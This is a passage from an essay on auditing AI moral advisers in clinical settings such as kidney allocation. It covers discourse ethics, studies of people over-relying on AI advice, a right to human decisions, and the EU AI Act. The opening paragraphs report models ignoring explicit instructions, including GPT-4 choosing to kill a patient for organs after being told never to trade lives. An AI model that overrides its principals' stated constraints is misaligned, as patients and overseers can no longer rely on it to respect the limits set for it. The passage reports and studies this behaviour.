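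They also say o3-mini failed by ignoring the instruction to balance dignity against lives saved. This is less convincing, because someone can balance the two and still decide to save the larger number. The instruction didn't say how much weight each should get.

In one dilemma, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use her organs to save five others. GPT-4 chose to do this almost every time, even when told never to trade lives. In dilemmas that weren't about trolleys, the researchers had added a line about pulling a lever, which may have made the killing less obvious. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, and newer ones may follow instructions better. But a hospital that tells its AI adviser to ignore past drinking still can't assume the adviser will comply, and should repeat the audit after any correction.

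### Discussion among those affected

Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation*, would base clinical decision support on discourse ethics, a theory associated with Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas. According to this theory, a moral rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion. They must all be able to take part as equals, question any claim and express their needs, without pressure. Unlike a survey of existing opinions, such a discussion requires people to defend their opinions and may change them.

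In the kidney case, people on the waiting list would help write the rule on past drinking. A heavy drinker who has stopped could ask why his past should count, and a surgeon would have to give him a medical reason or withdraw the claim that it should. The penalty would be dropped if nobody could defend it to him.

Lozano also recommends a more concrete procedure, based on a psychological theory that people judge the person acting, the deed and its consequences. Designers would write scenarios that vary all three, such as a kind person telling a lie that injures someone. Experts would score each part separately, explain their scores, and then discuss the scenarios as a group. Designers would train the system on the results, and the experts would review its advice.

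This procedure fits badly with discourse ethics, the theory behind it, which gives the decisive role to those affected. Lozano criticises experts who decide without consulting them, yet only the experts score the scenarios. Patients could join the discussion, but some will be too ill and others haven't become patients yet, so someone would have to speak for them. A discussion may also end without agreement while a donated kidney still has to be allocated. The paper reports no test of the procedure, so it is unknown whether such a group would produce better advice than a survey or a panel of ethicists.

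The paper also distinguishes systems that support the *process* of deciding, by setting out the facts and considerations, from systems that support a particular *outcome*, by directing the user to an answer. A literature review that Lozano cites concludes that the second kind discourages people from thinking for themselves. This gives the hospital a reason to show surgeons the arguments for both patients, particularly in the cases that the audit found to be close.

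### Whether people take the advice

A well-audited adviser helps patients only if it improves the decisions people make. Early experiments suggested that people might follow moral advice from AI too readily. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, asked people to choose between a friend and a stranger in one of three situations, such as deciding who should get the next place on a kidney waiting list. An adviser told them whether favouring the friend was acceptable. Some participants believed the adviser was an impartial person, and others believed it was an algorithm trained on impartial people's judgements.

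The 633 participants in the first experiment rated their inclination from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger). Advice that favouring the friend was acceptable, rather than unacceptable, moved their ratings about 13 points towards the friend when it came from the algorithm and 16 points when it came from a person. The difference between the two advisers was not statistically significant.

In later experiments, people followed the algorithm even when they knew nothing about its training, or when they had read that it imitated convicted criminals. Advice from a human convict had no such influence. This weakens the proposal that developers should simply state whose values a system follows, since users may read the statement and take the advice anyway. In another experiment from that period, people considered human experts more morally trustworthy but less capable than AI ones, and they accepted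 the AI's recommendations more often.

Meincke and colleagues found more reluctance to choose AI advice in their main study of 642 people. Before seeing any advice, participants said they would prefer ChatGPT to a human expert for 27.4% of the dilemmas. A second group read advice from both, with the sources labelled, and chose the AI's 46.8% of the time. A third group read the same advice without labels and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time.

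The first group said whom they would want advice from, while the other two said which advice was more useful, so the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% doesn't show that good advice persuaded people. The second and third groups answered the same question, and comparing them shows that labelling advice as AI-generated reduced the share of people who found it more useful by about seven percentage points. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let users consider the arguments before revealing the source, though they recognise that this might be manipulative. Hiding the source from an audit panel doesn't raise this problem, because the panel isn't deciding what happens to a patient.

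Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement about decisions from agreement about reasons. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a parent must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. For someone who puts family first, the advisers' answers were of these kinds:

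- Keep the family time, because being there is how you care for your children.
- Keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger job later.
- Take the promotion, because the money will help you care for your children.

One adviser shared both the person's reasons and the decision that her values seemed to favour, another shared only the decision, and a third shared only the reasons. When participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar problem, they picked the one that shared only the reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both 31% of the time, and the one that shared only the decision 29% of the time.

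Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice that challenges their decision but starts from their own values. However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire rather than asking her. A parent who values family may want the promotion for the reason the third adviser gave. Sharing a person's reasons also made no detectable difference when the advisers recommended the decision her values seemed to favour, so the study doesn't show that people generally care more about reasons than decisions. It does support recording reasons and decisions separately in an audit, because agreement on the decision didn't fully explain which adviser people chose.

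Participants then considered giving the advisers new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates. They refused all three advisers 12% of the time when the adviser would only advise them, and 38% of the time when it would act for them on the same tasks. The choices were hypothetical, but the difference suggests that many people who would accept advice don't want to hand over the decision.

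These studies measured preferences and influence, so none of them shows whether AI advice improves moral decisions. The hospital could come closer to finding out by giving surgeons past cases and recording their choices before and after they see the advice. Its blind panel could then judge the choices that changed. If surgeons abandoned well-justified decisions as often as poor ones, the advice would be changing their decisions without improving them.

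### Whether some patients are owed a human decision

Some philosophers object to AI making certain decisions even if its verdicts are always right. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a doctor has duties to her patients because of her relationship with them. Respecting a patient as a person requires someone to understand what the decision means for that patient's life and take responsibility for it, which Susienka calls bearing the moral weight. She argues that an AI system can't do this, because it isn't vulnerable as people are and can't take responsibility. If nobody else does it either, a patient who is refused a kidney is wronged, even if the refusal was correct.

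Susienka thinks handing over such decisions also harms the people who do it, because they lose practice in moral judgement and stop asking whether the rules are good. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which cases those are.

Susienka argues in part that a statistical prediction treats a patient as a member of a group instead of as an individual. This objection is too broad, since it would also apply to doctors who rely on survival statistics. Many countries already use a points formula to rank patients for kidneys from dead donors, and few people seem to think the formula itself degrades patients. An impersonal rule may even show patients respect if it was made openly and protects them from a surgeon's favouritism. But someone still has to answer for the rule and explain the result to the patient,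 and this is the stronger part of her argument.

The argument has force as an objection to delegation. It doesn't rule out advice, because a surgeon can consider a recommendation, make the decision her own and explain it to both patients. Susienka thinks the failure lies in reporting an AI's conclusion without endorsing it. But she doubts that letting people override the system is enough, since people under pressure to be efficient will rarely do so. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such people may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for systems they only partly control.

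The objection therefore applies to advice when the surgeon's approval has become a formality. A low rate of overrides doesn't prove this, because she may agree with good advice. Better evidence would be that she can't explain the choice without citing the adviser, or that she approves recommendations she would have rejected if she had judged the case first. Recording her own choice before she sees the advice would help detect this and keep her in practice.

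### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for *high-risk* systems, including many medical devices and, as Engel and colleagues note, systems that help judges apply the law. Developers must check their training and testing data for biases that could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. A prejudice against drinkers in the survey answers could fall under this duty if it affected who received treatment.

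The Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to trust the output automatically, and can disregard or override that output. This doesn't guarantee that a surgeon will think independently, and the Act doesn't specify whose moral judgements should be the standard for her AI adviser.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists individually, such as assisting judges, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.
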